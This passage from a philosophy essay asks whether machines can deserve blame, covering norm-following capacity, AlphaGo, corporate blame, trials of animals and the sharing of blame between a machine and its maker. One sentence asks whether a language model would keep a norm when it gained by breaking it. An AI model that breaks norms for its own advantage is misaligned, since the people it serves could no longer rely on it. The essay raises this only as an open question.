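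The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that the objection about programmed rules ignores machine learning. Its example is AlphaGo, which learned to play the board game Go better than any human. AlphaGo shows that a machine can do more than its programmers know how to do, but finding a winning move is different from recognising that a neighbour's property is a reason not to open a valve.

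A more promising argument starts from what eligibility requires. Malle's criterion, the ability to understand and follow norms, doesn't mention consciousness, so a machine could in principle meet it. A language model can already explain why people shouldn't flood their neighbours' cellars. It is less clear whether such a system would reliably keep to that norm when it had something to gain by breaking it, or change its behaviour after criticism. (Beckers's control condition, which asks only that the program is running correctly, is much easier to meet.)

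People already blame companies, and some philosophers think they are right to, although a company has no feelings of its own. Stuart and Kneer use companies as a middle case between humans and machines for this reason. But a company consists of people who can feel guilty and appreciate reasons on its behalf, and an AI system doesn't. Migle Laukyte, by contrast, argues that it was a mistake to give corporations rights meant for humans and that we shouldn't repeat it with machines.

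Stuart and Kneer also suggest that if enough people blame machines, the practice will eventually acquire moral and legal significance, even if it rests on a mistake. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to study what people do, but that significance wouldn't make the blame deserved. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, and nobody now thinks the pigs deserved blame.

If a machine could deserve blame, and Blomberg is right that blame for one act needn't be divided, the machine and the company that developed it could both be fully blameworthy. Participants who blame the company less because they blame the machine more are treating blame as a fixed quantity, and may be blaming the company too little.
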